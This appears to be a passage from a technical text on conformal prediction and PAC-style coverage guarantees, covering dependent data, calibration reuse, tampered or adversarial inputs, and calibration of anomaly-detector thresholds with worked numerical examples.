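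*Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) proves that ordinary split conformal prediction, without discarding any points, satisfies both a marginal and a high-probability guarantee on stationary β-mixing data, each at a slightly worse error level. The proof compares the data with a series of independent blocks, but the user does not have to choose a block length. This penalty can still be large in a small sample. With 1,000 calibration points and ε and δ at 5%, the calibration part of the paper's sharper formula comes to about 3 percentage points even if the dependence is negligible, whereas the exact binomial calculation for i.i.d. data adds 1.2.

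Other methods build blocks into the procedure. Oliveira and colleagues describe one by Chernozhukov and colleagues that rearranges whole blocks of a series. It needs only a weaker form of mixing, but its guarantee for non-exchangeable data requires the trained score to approach an ideal score as data accumulate. It therefore loses the main advantage of conformal methods, that they work with any model.

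All of these guarantees depend on a mixing rate that the user has to assume or estimate. Zheng and Proutiere estimated theirs for the exchange rate from autocorrelations, the correlations between a series and its own past, assuming that these decay about as fast as β. Rare, long-lasting conditions such as a market crisis or a winter of fog could be absent from the recording and still cause most future errors.

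### Using the calibration set more than once

Even if the calibration cases are independent of each other, the model must not have been trained on them. A model scores its training images too favourably, so calibrating on them sets the threshold too high. Using the calibration cases less directly, for example by stopping training when the error on them is lowest, has a smaller effect in the same direction.

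Choosing between finished models using the calibration sample can also void the guarantee. Suppose a developer calibrates 20 models on the same 1,000 images and keeps the one with the smallest sets. Each threshold has up to a 5% chance of being too high. Thresholds that are too high produce small sets, so this choice favours the models whose calibration failed. The chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound). Here that sum is 100%, so the chosen model has no guarantee.

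The standard correction is to calibrate each of M models at a failure probability of δ/M. The chance that any of them fails is then at most δ, whichever one the developer keeps. With δ = 5% and 20 models, each model is calibrated at 0.25%. The number of permitted misses falls from 38 to 31, and the smallest usable calibration set grows from 59 cases to 117. The list of models must be complete and fixed in advance. The correction doesn't cover a 21st model designed in response to the results, even if the developer adds it to the list, because the calibration data has influenced its design.

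The developer can instead split the images, choosing a model on 500 of them and calibrating it on the other 500. The binomial rule then permits 16 misses, or 3.2%, almost the same rate as the 3.1% under the union bound. The developer may compare any number of models on the first half, in any order. The two approaches are about equal for a short list of models, but only the split works for an open-ended search.

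Trying several error levels is easier to correct for, because the candidates differ only in their threshold. Bian and Barber prove the split conformal guarantee with an inequality that holds for all thresholds at once. With 1,000 cases and δ = 5%, the true miscoverage exceeds the observed share of misses by no more than 3.9 percentage points at every threshold. The developer can therefore compare any number of levels, pick the best, and add 3.9 points to its observed share of misses. This margin is the same as Hoeffding's, which is wider than necessary for a single level fixed beforehand, but here it also covers the choice among levels. If the developer chooses among M models as well, δ/M replaces δ in the formula, so the margin grows only with the square root of ln M and is 5.5 points for 20 models.

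### Methods without a separate calibration set

Holding back calibration data leaves less for training, which matters when labels are scarce. Several methods use every case for both training and calibration. Full conformal prediction refits the model for each candidate answer. The jackknife+ fits n models, each without one case, and measures the error on the case left out. CV+ divides the data into folds and does the same with one fold at a time. All three have marginal guarantees, though the worst-case error level is about 2ε for the jackknife+ and CV+.

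Bian and Barber show that only CV+ also has a PAC guarantee without further assumptions. For folds of m cases, its miscoverage is at most

2ε + √( 2 ln(K/δ) / m )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Each fold is a held-out set for the model trained without it, so its errors are independent once that model is fixed. In the jackknife+, every case helps to train the models that judge the other cases, so no such independence exists. Bian and Barber prove that the jackknife+ has the same worst case as full conformal prediction, in which close to a fraction ε of training draws produce a predictor that is almost always wrong.

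They call the learning algorithms behind this worst case extremely unrealistic, and they also ran a simulation with ridge regression, an ordinary method. With 500 training cases and a target error of 10%, all four methods stayed near or below the target when there were 125, 250 or 1,000 variables. With 500 variables, changing a single training case greatly changes the fitted model, and the error of full conformal prediction and the jackknife+ was far above 10% in many of the 200 trials, while the error of CV+ stayed well below 10%.

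Stable training removes the problem. Pournaderi and Xiang assume uniform stability, meaning that dropping one training case changes each prediction by at most a small amount. Ridge regression on bounded data has this property. With some further conditions on the model and the data, they obtain a PAC-type guarantee for all three methods at ε plus a margin that shrinks as 1/√n. The margin also grows roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so the guarantee is of little use for a deep network with millions of weights.

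*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (Cheng, Liang and Barber, 2026) covers models that learn from a stream of data, where each new case tests the current model and then helps train the next one. If the data are exchangeable, the marginal probability of a miss is at most 2ε, however the model evolves. The simple proof of this bound requires i.i.d. data, because under exchangeability alone the new case may depend on the earlier case that the method compares it with. The PAC guarantee also requires i.i.d. data.

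| Method | Error level in the PAC guarantee, before a margin for sample size | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | ε | none |
| CV+ | 2ε | large folds |
| Rolling | 2ε | none |
| Full conformal, jackknife+ | ε | stable training |

All entries assume i.i.d. data, but their margins differ greatly. With 1,000 cases in five folds and ε and δ at 5%, the CV+ bound is 31%. The rolling bound is still about 34% after 40,000 cases, and its margin falls to 5 points only after about 960,000. Measured errors are much lower. In a linear regression with 40,000 cases, Cheng and colleagues found coverage extremely close to the target, but they also prove that the factor of two cannot be improved without an assumption such as stability. So a developer who needs a certified limit of 5% from a few thousand labelled cases still has to hold some of them back.

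### Altered calibration data

An attacker who can change calibration cases will usually want the threshold too high, so that the system misses more true answers, and can achieve this by replacing hard cases with easy ones. If the developer can limit the number of altered cases to m, permitting k − m misses instead of k restores the guarantee.

The proof compares the altered sample with the clean one that the developer should have had.

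1. The developer sets the threshold at altered score number k − m + 1, so at most k − m altered scores lie below it.
2. Changing m cases can change the number of scores below any given value by at most m. At most k clean scores therefore lie below the threshold.
3. The threshold is then no higher than clean score number k + 1, which is where the ordinary rule would have put it.
4. Lowering a threshold never adds misses, and the ordinary threshold fails with probability at most δ. The new threshold therefore fails with probability at most δ too.

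The counting argument holds for any choice of m altered cases, so it covers an attacker who sees the whole calibration set and alters the worst m. It also covers an attacker who deletes m hard cases. Allowing k − m misses among the remaining cases then gives the same protection, with k computed for the original sample size. Added cases cannot raise the threshold as long as the developer computes k from the number of genuine cases.

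With 1,000 calibration cases and ε and δ both at 5%, the rule permits k = 38 misses. Protecting against 10 altered cases lowers this to 28. If no attack takes place, the protection reduces average miscoverage from 3.9% to 2.9% but makes the prediction sets larger. The rule can protect against at most 38 altered cases, or 3.8% of the sample. With the minimum sample of 59 cases, k = 0, so the rule cannot protect against even one. Accidental labelling errors also count towards m, the number of altered cases the rule allows for.

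The adjustment protects coverage, but an attacker can still make the prediction sets larger and so less useful. Giving 10 calibration cases very low scores lowers the threshold from the 29th lowest clean score to the 19th, which enlarges every set. An attacker who alters more cases than the developer allowed for could force the system to return every possible answer.

The guarantee holds for any model, including one trained on tampered data, provided that the calibration and future cases are clean draws from the same distribution. If the tampering planted a hidden trigger in the model, that condition fails once someone puts the trigger into real inputs, because the calibration set contains no such inputs.

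### Inputs changed after calibration

An input altered to fool the model is no longer a random draw from the calibration distribution. If small changes to every image can lower the true label's score below the threshold, coverage under attack is zero. This doesn't contradict the PAC guarantee, and more calibration data would not help.

Robust conformal methods rely on a bound, Δ, on how much an attacker's permitted changes to an input can lower any answer's score. The classifier returns every answer that scores at least the threshold minus Δ, so a true answer that reaches the threshold on the clean input also reaches the lowered threshold on the altered one. Miscoverage under attack is therefore no higher than ordinary miscoverage on clean inputs, and the PAC guarantee still holds with the same ε and δ.

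The difficulty is to prove a useful Δ for a deep network. Randomised smoothing does so by replacing each score with its average over many copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise added. An attacker who changes the input only slightly barely changes the distribution of these noisy copies, so the average cannot move far. For scores between 0 and 1, noise of standard deviation σ, and changes of total size r (the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels), a threshold t becomes

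Φ( Φ⁻¹(t) − r/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The tissue image had scores of 0.60, 0.31 and 0.06, with 0.03 shared equally by the other six types. If these are smoothed scores, a threshold of 0.10 gives a set of two types. Protecting against changes of size σ/2 lowers the threshold to 0.037, which adds a third type. Protecting against changes of size 1.5σ lowers it to 0.0027, and the set then contains all nine types. Stronger noise allows larger changes for the same threshold, but it also blurs the image and makes the scores less informative.

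Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. The average over all possible noise is unknown, so the system estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and has to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.059. This is more than the lowered threshold of 0.037, so every type would have to enter the set. Using 10,000 copies reduces the margin to 0.019. The calibration scores need a similar allowance.

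Later variants address these drawbacks. Some use the whole distribution of noisy scores instead of only its mean, which gives a tighter limit on the attacker. Others record only whether each noisy score passes a fixed cut-off, so the exact Clopper-Pearson bound applies. If a type passes in none of 1,000 copies, this bound puts an upper limit of 0.007 on its probability of passing, compared with 0.059 from Hoeffding's inequality. Another approach uses no noise and trains a network whose output provably cannot change faster than a set rate. One run per image is then enough, but this restricts the choice of network and can lower its accuracy. Formal verification, which computes bounds on a network's output over a whole neighbourhood of the input, works with existing networks but becomes slow or imprecise for large ones.

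Each of these certificates holds for one type of change up to a fixed size. A limit on the summed change in pixel values does not include rotating the image or placing an object in the scene, since either can alter many pixels by a large amount. A certificate of coverage also does not prevent an attacker from making the prediction sets too large for the user to act on.

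## Bounding false alarms and missed anomalies

A threshold calibrated on normal cases limits an anomaly detector's false positive rate (the share of normal cases it flags) but not its false negative rate (the share of anomalies it passes as normal). Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, measured both on photographs of manufactured parts, using 150 normal images for calibration, with ε at 10% and δ at 5%. Across nine combinations of detector and imaging method, the average false positive rate was between 4.8% and 6.8%, well below the 10% limit. The same detectors flagged between 8.9% and 70.7% of the images with small defects.

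The share of defects caught can also vary widely between calibration sets. For the combination that best ranked defects above normal parts, it ranged from 45.5% to 87.9% over three data splits. The threshold here is the ninth-highest of 150 normal scores, and a small shift in that score can change whether many defects are caught.

In a second test, on magnetic tiles, Deng calibrated six times, and one run had a false positive rate of 12.3%. The guarantee allows for this, because at these settings each calibration fails with a probability of up to 3.1%. The chance of at least one failure in six is therefore at most 18%. But the tile images may also have come in production batches, in which case they were not independent.

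### Two thresholds on one score

A developer who has labelled anomalies can calibrate a second threshold on them. *PAC-Wrap* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2022) does this for any detector that gives each input an anomaly score, without changing the detector. It applies the binomial rule once to each class.

1. On the normal calibration cases, find k for the chosen ε and δ. Set the false-positive threshold at normal score number k + 1, counting from the highest, so that at most k normal cases score above it.
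2. On the labelled anomalies, find k again, with their own ε and δ. Set the false-negative threshold at anomaly score number k + 1, counting from the lowest, so that at most k anomalies score below it.

With 1,000 normal cases, 200 anomalies and every tolerance at 5%, k is 38 for the normal cases and 4 for the anomalies. The false-positive threshold is the 39th highest normal score, and the false-negative threshold is the 5th lowest anomaly score.

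If the first calibration succeeds, any cut-off at or above the false-positive threshold keeps the false positive rate within its ε. If the second succeeds, any cut-off at or below the false-negative threshold keeps the false negative rate within its own ε. Each calibration fails with probability at most 5%, so both limits hold together with probability at least 90%.

Each class needs at least 59 independent cases at these tolerances. That is rarely a problem for normal cases, but anomalies are usually scarce. The bound on missed anomalies also covers only the kinds of anomaly represented in the calibration sample.

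Li and colleagues also limit the overall error rate to the larger of the two error levels. This limit is less informative than the separate limits when anomalies are rare. If one case in 10,000 is anomalous, a detector that never raises an alarm has an overall error rate of 0.01% but misses every anomaly.

### When the detector abstains

A score below both thresholds means "normal", and a score above both means "anomaly". The result for scores in between depends on which threshold is lower.

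| Lower threshold | Labels that a score in between allows | Can one cut-off meet both limits? |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive | neither | yes |
| False-negative | both | not with these thresholds |

Suppose first that the two classes barely overlap, with the false-positive threshold at 0.30 and the false-negative threshold at 0.55. A score of 0.40 is unusually high for a normal case and unusually low for an anomaly, so the prediction set is empty. Li and colleagues let the detector abstain here, although any single cut-off from 0.30 to 0.55 would satisfy both limits without abstaining. Abstaining is still sensible if a person can look at the case, since it resembles neither class.

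When the scores of normal and anomalous examples overlap more, the order of the two thresholds reverses. If the false-positive threshold is 0.70 and the false-negative threshold is 0.40, a score of 0.55 is plausible for either class, so the prediction set contains both labels. Any cut-off low enough to limit missed anomalies is too low to limit false alarms. The detector can meet both limits only by abstaining on scores between 0.40 and 0.70.

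Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, work out how abstention affects the error rate of the remaining answers. An empty set always counts as an error and a set with both labels never does. If the sets err at a rate of exactly ε, the error rate among single-label answers is therefore

(ε − share of empty sets) / (share of single-label sets)

For a threshold calibrated on held-out data, ε is an upper limit that holds with probability 1 − δ, so the formula also gives only an upper limit. With ε at 5%, no empty sets and abstention on 40% of cases, up to 8.3% of the answers can be wrong. The effect can be much larger within one class. A detector that abstains on 80% of all anomalies and labels another 5% as normal satisfies a 5% limit on misses, but it misclassifies 25% of the anomalies for which it gives an answer.

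Some detectors also abstain too often to be useful. In one example from Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour classifier with 100 training cases gave a single label for at most about 40% of cases, whatever the error level.

### Raising ε until one cut-off meets both limits

For systems that cannot abstain, Li and colleagues raise the error levels until the false-positive threshold is no higher than the false-negative one. Their algorithm first computes both thresholds at the requested levels. If the false-positive threshold is higher, it adds 10 percentage points to both levels and recalculates, keeping the two values of δ the same, and repeats this until the condition is met. The developer can then use any cut-off between the thresholds, and Li and colleagues take the midpoint. They claim that the overall error rate is at most the final ε, with a failure probability of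 at most the sum of the two values of δ.

Raising ε permits more errors in both classes, so the false-positive threshold moves down through the normal scores and the false-negative threshold moves up through the anomaly scores until they meet. The detector's scores do not change, so the ε at which the thresholds meet mostly reflects how much the two classes' scores overlap.

The final ε also depends on the calibration scores, but the binomial rule requires the developer to fix ε before seeing them. Li and colleagues do not correct for trying multiple levels. The following analysis of whether they need to is not from their paper.

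A level is feasible if some cut-off keeps both true error rates within it. At an infeasible level, two good thresholds are always in the wrong order, because otherwise a cut-off between them would meet both limits. So the algorithm can stop at an infeasible level only if at least one threshold is bad. Stopping at the first level where the order is right creates a bias towards calibration samples that make the detector look better than it is.

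However, the number of infeasible levels tried does not matter. Thresholds in the right order at one level are also in the right order at every higher level. If the algorithm stops at any infeasible level, at least one threshold must also be bad at the highest infeasible level. The probability that at least one is bad there is at most the sum of the two values of δ, or 10% in the example.

Feasible levels add to this 10% because each can also have a bad threshold. With 1,000 cases per class and steps of 10 points, the algorithm almost always stops by the second feasible level, so the failure probability is at most about 30%, with 10% for all infeasible levels together and 10% for each of the two feasible ones. The true probability is lower because the failures overlap, but it can exceed the claimed 10%. At ε = 5%, each threshold is bad for 4.3% of samples, so the algorithm can stop at an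 infeasible first level in up to 8.4% of calibrations, without counting any later failures.

A union bound over every level of ε that the algorithm could reach restores the guarantee. Starting from 5%, it could reach ten levels, so each threshold needs a failure probability of 0.5% instead of 5%. With 1,000 cases and ε at 25%, this lowers the number of errors permitted in a class from 227 to 214. The correction lowers the limit only slightly when data are plentiful, and a developer who plans to search for ε should apply it.

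With much finer steps, the union bound becomes loose. The developer can instead use Bian and Barber's inequality, which covers every error level at once but adds a fixed margin. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) describes a margin that is narrower at small error levels, where most users need it. PAC-Wrap would require a separate margin for each class.

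Sarkar and Kuchibhotla also mention choosing ε on a separate part of the data, but this would use up some of the developer's few anomalies. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) obtains a marginal guarantee using e-values, a measure of statistical evidence that stays valid when the error level depends on the data.

A developer can avoid the search by fixing only the limit on false alarms, as in Neyman-Pearson classification, which limits one error rate and minimizes the other. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes a threshold rule for this, the umbrella algorithm, which uses ranked scores as the binomial rule does. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) adds a high-probability limit on the second error rate at the chosen threshold.

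Only the normal cases determine an anomaly detector's cut-off, so the labelled anomalies can test it independently. The Clopper-Pearson bound then applies without correction. If four of 40 labelled anomalies score below the cut-off, the false negative rate is at most 21% with 95% confidence. The developer gets this bound from the data rather than choosing it in advance, as with the ε that PAC-Wrap's search returns.

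### Repeated calibration on simulated data, thyroid records and digits

Li and colleagues first tested each threshold separately, with ε and δ both set to 5%. They used two datasets. One was simulated from two clusters and had 2,000 calibration cases in each class. The other was a set of thyroid records, with hypothyroidism as the anomaly and 432 calibration cases in total. In each test, they pooled the calibration and test cases and treated the pool as the whole population so that they could compute the true error rates. They then drew 4,000 new calibration sets from the pool and counted how often an error rate exceeded 5%.

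They repeated this for two detectors and three sizes of calibration set. Every 95% confidence interval for the share of failed calibrations lay below 5%. The intervals ranged from 2.0% to 4.8% on the simulated data and from 0.6% to 3.7% on the thyroid records. The experiment confirms the calculation, but because random draws from a pool are independent by construction, it cannot show whether the patients of a real clinic would satisfy the assumption.

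Li and colleagues attribute the very low failure rates on the thyroid records to the small calibration set. Rounding is a more likely cause, because k, the number of permitted errors, must be a whole number. With 92 cases the rule permits no errors, and the threshold is bad for 0.9% of calibration samples. With 93 cases it permits one error, and this rises to 5.0%. The thyroid results fit this explanation, because both detectors broke the false-positive limit least often with the middle size of calibration set, and a steady effect of sample size would not produce that pattern.

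In another experiment, Li and colleagues compared PAC-Wrap with a 2014 method by Jing Lei that sets an ordinary conformal threshold for each class. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 0, 6 and 9 as the normal class and 8 as the anomaly. They ran 300 trials, each with 865 normal and 170 anomalous images for calibration.

| Result over 300 trials | Class-wise conformal | PAC-Wrap |
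|---|---|---|
| Average false positive rate | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Average false negative rate | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Trials with false positive rate above 5% (95% interval) | 34.4–45.8% | 0.1–2.4% |
| Trials with false negative rate above 5% (95% interval) | 49.8–61.4% | 0–1.8% |
| Cases without a single answer | 22.2% | 34.5% |

The conformal thresholds had average error rates very close to 5%, as expected from their marginal guarantee, but the error rate exceeded the limit in nearly half the trials.

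PAC-Wrap avoided this by abstaining on another 12% of cases. Much of this abstention is due to the small number of anomalies. For 170 anomalies the rule permits three misses, or 1.8%, whereas for 865 normal images it permits 32 errors, or 3.7%. PAC-Wrap's class-weighted average error was about 3.5% of all images, but about 5.3% of those it answered.

### Detectors that needed a much higher ε

Li and colleagues tested a harder requirement than the thyroid and digit experiments did, that a single cut-off meet both limits. They used DevNet, a neural network that learns from many ordinary cases and a few labelled anomalies. The cases labelled as anomalies were successful marketing calls in *campaign* (roughly 10% of the data), photographs of bald celebrities in *celeba* (under 3%) and people with high incomes in *census* (6%). They also tested time-series networks on spacecraft telemetry from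 NASA and on monitoring data from an internet company's servers.

| Data | Requested ε | Final ε | Measured error rates of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *campaign* | 5% | 35% | 25.9% and 26.7% |
| *celeba* | 5% | 15% | 9.7% and 12.1% |
| *census* | 5% | 25% | 20.2% and 23.0% |
| NASA, six channels | 10% | 40–50% | 24.6–44.8% |
| Servers, six settings | 10% | 60–80% | 15.8–78.1% |

The paper's overall error rates match its stated shares of anomalies only if we swap its labels for false positives and false negatives, so we can't tell from the table which rate is which. Both rates are below the final ε in every row.

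PAC-Wrap balanced the two error rates, but DevNet's own cut-off did not. Li and colleagues chose that cut-off to give the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. One of its error rates was 5.5% or less on each dataset, while the other was 99.8% on *campaign*, 45.6% on *celeba* and 56.1% on *census*.

With two thresholds and abstention, DevNet stayed within the original 5% limit in all three cases, with error rates between 2.6% and 4.8%. In the table, about 26% of each class in *campaign* fell on the wrong side of the single cut-off, but under 5% did with two thresholds. More than a fifth of each class must therefore have scored between the thresholds, where the detector gives no answer.

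The NASA channels had only 30 to 40 labelled anomalies, too few to set ε and δ to 5%, so Li and colleagues started with both at 10%. With 37 or fewer anomalies, the rule then permits no misses, so a single low-scoring anomaly determines the threshold. The algorithm had to raise ε to 40% for three channels and 50% for the other three. More labelled anomalies would have allowed a somewhat lower ε, but measured error rates of 25% to 45% show that the classes also overlap heavily.

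An error level of 50% has no practical value, because a detector that tossed a coin for each case would meet the same limit, flagging half of the normal cases and missing half of the anomalies. The server results, at 60% and 80%, are weaker still. Random flagging gives false positive and false negative rates that add up to 100%, whatever share of cases it flags. In the server experiments the two rates added up to between 90% and 98%, so the detector barely distinguished anomalies from normal operation. Li and colleagues count these results as successes because every error rate stayed below its final limit, but an algorithm that can raise ε without a ceiling will nearly always reach a limit it can meet. A developer should set the highest acceptable ε in advance and consider the detector inadequate if it needs a higher one.

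### False alarms per hour

Even a 5% false positive rate can be far too high. A camera that records ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, and at 5% the detector may flag 1,800 normal ones. These alarms can cluster because successive frames look alike. A single three-minute stretch of odd-looking road would account for all 1,800. The guarantee limits the share of normal frames that are flagged, but a driver or operator cares about the number of separate interruptions.

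Abstentions add work if someone has to review them. At the 34.5% abstention rate Li and colleagues measured on digits, the same camera would send about 12,400 frames an hour for review.

The share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate π, the share of all cases that are anomalous. For a detector that catches a share s of the anomalies and flags a share f of the normal cases, it is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

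Suppose that one frame in 10,000 is anomalous, and that the detector misses 5% of anomalous frames and flags 5% of normal ones. At 10 frames per second, an hour of driving contains 3.6 anomalous frames on average. The detector flags 3.4 of them along with 1,800 normal frames, so only about one alarm in 530 is real. Anyone who checks the alarms will soon learn to ignore them, even though both error rates are within their limits.

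Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection, the search for attacks in computer activity, in a 2000 paper. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats his medical example, in which a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test has a 1% false positive rate. Even if the test detects every case, a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. People tend to focus on the low false positive rate and forget how rare the disease is, which is called the base-rate fallacy.

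The same work reports that, for this reason, its own detector of malicious commands raised far more false alarms than its developers had expected. They decided against a stricter threshold, which would have missed more attacks, and they recommend having analysts sift through the alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false positive rates around 1%, with rare exceptions near 0.1%.

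In the driving example, half of the alarms would be real if the false positive rate fell to about 0.0095% and the detector still caught 95% of anomalies. Certifying that rate at δ = 5% takes at least 31,500 independent normal cases. A limit of one false alarm an hour is stricter and takes about 108,000. The camera records that many frames in three hours, but they are not independent. If frames had to be a minute apart to be close to independent, the recording would have to last 75 days. Raising the detector's threshold to reduce false alarms would also make it miss more anomalies, unless it separated normal cases from anomalies extremely well.

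*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision, the share of alarms that are real, and discussing false positives in relation to the base rate, so that readers can judge the workload. A test set with a higher share of anomalies than real use overstates precision. The detector in the driving example would have a precision of 95% on a test set with equal numbers of normal and anomalous inputs, compared with 0.2% on the road.

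Other methods directly control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) argues that this rate is often more relevant to an operator than the error rate for each case, since lowering the error rate for each case also makes the detector miss more genuine anomalies. PAC-Wrap cannot limit the false discovery rate without further information, because its two thresholds do not depend on how common anomalies are. If the developer knows that at least a share π of future cases will be anomalous, putting π and the two certified error rates into the formula gives a lower limit on precision. However, π is hard to estimate when anomalies are rare, and in the driving example precision is almost proportional to it.

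## Guarantees when anomalies are unlabelled or new

PAC-Wrap limits missed anomalies by calibrating on labelled anomalies. Without them, a developer can still limit false alarms, but normal data contain no information about how anomalies score.

Suppose normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all anomalies are spread evenly over one of 20 equal intervals of that range. A developer who knew the interval could catch every anomaly by flagging only that interval, with a false positive rate of 5%. But the normal data are the same whichever interval contains the anomalies, so any detector built from them that flags 5% of normal inputs catches, on average over the 20 possible intervals, 5% of anomalies. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would do equally well, and more normal data would not help.

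Real detectors do better because many anomalies lie where normal inputs are rare. Scott and Blanchard (2009) point out in *Novelty detection* that most methods flag inputs from these sparse regions, which is the best rule if anomalies are spread uniformly over the input space. These methods can perform arbitrarily badly if anomalies instead cluster among normal inputs.

### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, calibrate a detector on n normal cases and convert each new score into a p-value:

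p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as unusual as the new one) / (n + 1)

Flagging every case with p ≤ 5% gives the same detector as the ordinary conformal threshold at ε = 5%. It therefore has the same marginal guarantee, that a normal case has a p-value of t or less with probability at most t.

With n calibration cases, an input's p-value cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1), however extreme the input is. This floor matters most when a developer tests many inputs at once. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the false discovery rate, sorts the p-values of m inputs and flags the r smallest, where r is the largest number for which the rth smallest p-value is at most r/m times the permitted rate. With 1,000 inputs and a limit of 10%, a single anomaly is flagged on its own only if its p-value is 0.01% or less, which requires at least 9,999 calibration cases. If 50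 anomalies all score above every calibration case, a p-value of 0.5% is low enough to flag them all, and 199 calibration cases are enough.

The p-values of different inputs also depend on one another, because they share a calibration set. If that set happens to contain few high-scoring normal cases, every new case looks more unusual than it is, and all the p-values are too small. Bates and colleagues show that the p-values of two normal cases have a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2).

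This correlation is tiny, but its effect adds up over many inputs. Fisher's combination test checks whether a batch contains any anomalies by summing the logarithms of its p-values, and it assumes that they are independent. When the calibration set is large and the batch is three times as large, a test designed to raise a false alarm on 5% of anomaly-free batches raises one on 20.5% of them. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is about 72% or more. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still limits the false discovery rate under this kind of dependence, but only on average over calibration sets.

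### Correcting p-values for a single calibration set

An operator with one calibration set needs p-values that are valid for that set. For each of the n calibration cases, some share of all normal cases is at least as unusual. These shares behave like n uniform draws, as with prediction sets. A normal case has a p-value of i/(n + 1) or less exactly when it is more unusual than the ith most unusual calibration case, and the probability of this is the ith smallest share. That share averages i/(n + 1) across calibration sets, but it is larger in an unlucky one.

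Bates and colleagues therefore compute limits b₁, b₂, …, bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every share is below its limit at the same time. The corrected p-value is bᵢ instead of i/(n + 1). One version of the correction has a simple formula for the smallest p-value:

b₁ = 1 − δ^(2/n) ≈ 2 ln(1/δ) / n

For 1,000 calibration cases and δ = 10%, this version gives the following values.

| Calibration scores at least as unusual | Ordinary p-value | Corrected p-value |
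|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.46% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 24 | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| 49 | 5.0% | 7.2% |

With a cut-off of 3%, the ordinary p-value flags an input that 24 calibration cases match or exceed, but the corrected p-value does not. If the developer had fixed that rank in advance, they could have used the binomial rule to certify a false positive rate of about 3.1%. The further increase to 3.8% covers every cut-off at once, so the developer can choose one after seeing the calibration scores. A fixed margin for all cut-offs would be simpler, but it would add three to four percentage points even to the smallest p-values, which matter most for detecting anomalies.

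Once the calibration set is fixed, the p-values of different inputs are independent, so Fisher's test and other methods that need independence work with the corrected values for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets.

Bates and colleagues compared the two kinds of p-value on seven benchmark datasets, using a tighter version of the correction with δ = 10%. Anomalies made up 10% of each test set, and the limit on the false discovery rate was 20%. The table shows the 90th percentile of the false discovery rate across calibrations and the average share of anomalies detected.

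| Data | False discovery rate, ordinary | False discovery rate, corrected | Anomalies caught, ordinary | Anomalies caught, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shuttle* | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| *Credit card* | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| *Digits* | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| *Mammography* | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| *ALOI* | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction removed almost no detections where the detector separated the classes well, but it removed more than three quarters of them on *Digits*. On *ALOI*, neither version caught a measurable share of the anomalies, although both met the limit on false discoveries.

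### Recovering anomaly scores by subtraction

A developer without labelled anomalies needs other information about the anomalies to limit how many are missed. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) gets this information from unlabelled data. Its example is a classifier that identifies insects in freshwater samples for environmental monitoring. Scientists have a collection that contains only known species. New field samples contain both known and unknown species, and the scientists may have a good estimate of the share of insects that belong to unknown species.

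Write F(x) for the share of cases that score x or lower on an anomaly detector, and π for the share of anomalies in the mixture. The mixture's distribution is a weighted average:

F_mixture(x) = (1 − π) F_normal(x) + π F_anomaly(x)

Rearranging it gives the distribution that the developer cannot observe directly:

F_anomaly(x) = [ F_mixture(x) − (1 − π) F_normal(x) ] / π

If the detector flags scores above x, F_anomaly(x) is its false negative rate. Suppose anomalies make up 10% of the mixture (π = 10%), and 95% of the clean cases and 86.5% of the mixture score below some cut-off. Normal cases below the cut-off make up 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% of the mixture. The remaining 1% of the mixture below the cut-off must be anomalies, so the detector misses 10% of all anomalies. The algorithm estimates this rate at every observed score and picks the highest cut-off where the estimate is no more than a target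 q.

The division by π magnifies sampling errors. In the example, if the mixture figure is one point too high, the estimated miss rate rises from 10% to 20%. Errors in the clean sample count almost as much. If neither estimated distribution is off by more than d at any score, the estimate for the anomalies is off by at most

d (2 − π) / π

A standard inequality limits d for a sample of size n. Liu and colleagues use it to show that the true miss rate is at most q + w, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each sample contains more than

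½ ln( 2 / (1 − √(1 − δ)) ) × ( (2 − π) / (πw) )²

cases. For a margin w of five percentage points and δ = 5%, the numbers are as follows.

| Anomaly share π | Largest magnification of errors | Cases needed in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 7,900 |
| 10% | 19 | 315,000 |
| 1% | 199 | 34.6 million |

When experts can label cases, using labels is far more efficient than the subtraction method. If 10% of cases are anomalies, an expert who labels 1,000 random cases from the mixture will find about 100 anomalies. With 100 labelled anomalies, the binomial rule guarantees a miss rate of at most 10% at δ = 5%, provided the detector misses no more than four of them. The subtraction method is therefore most useful when the share of anomalies is known but labelling individual cases is impractical.

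### Why the anomaly share has to come from outside

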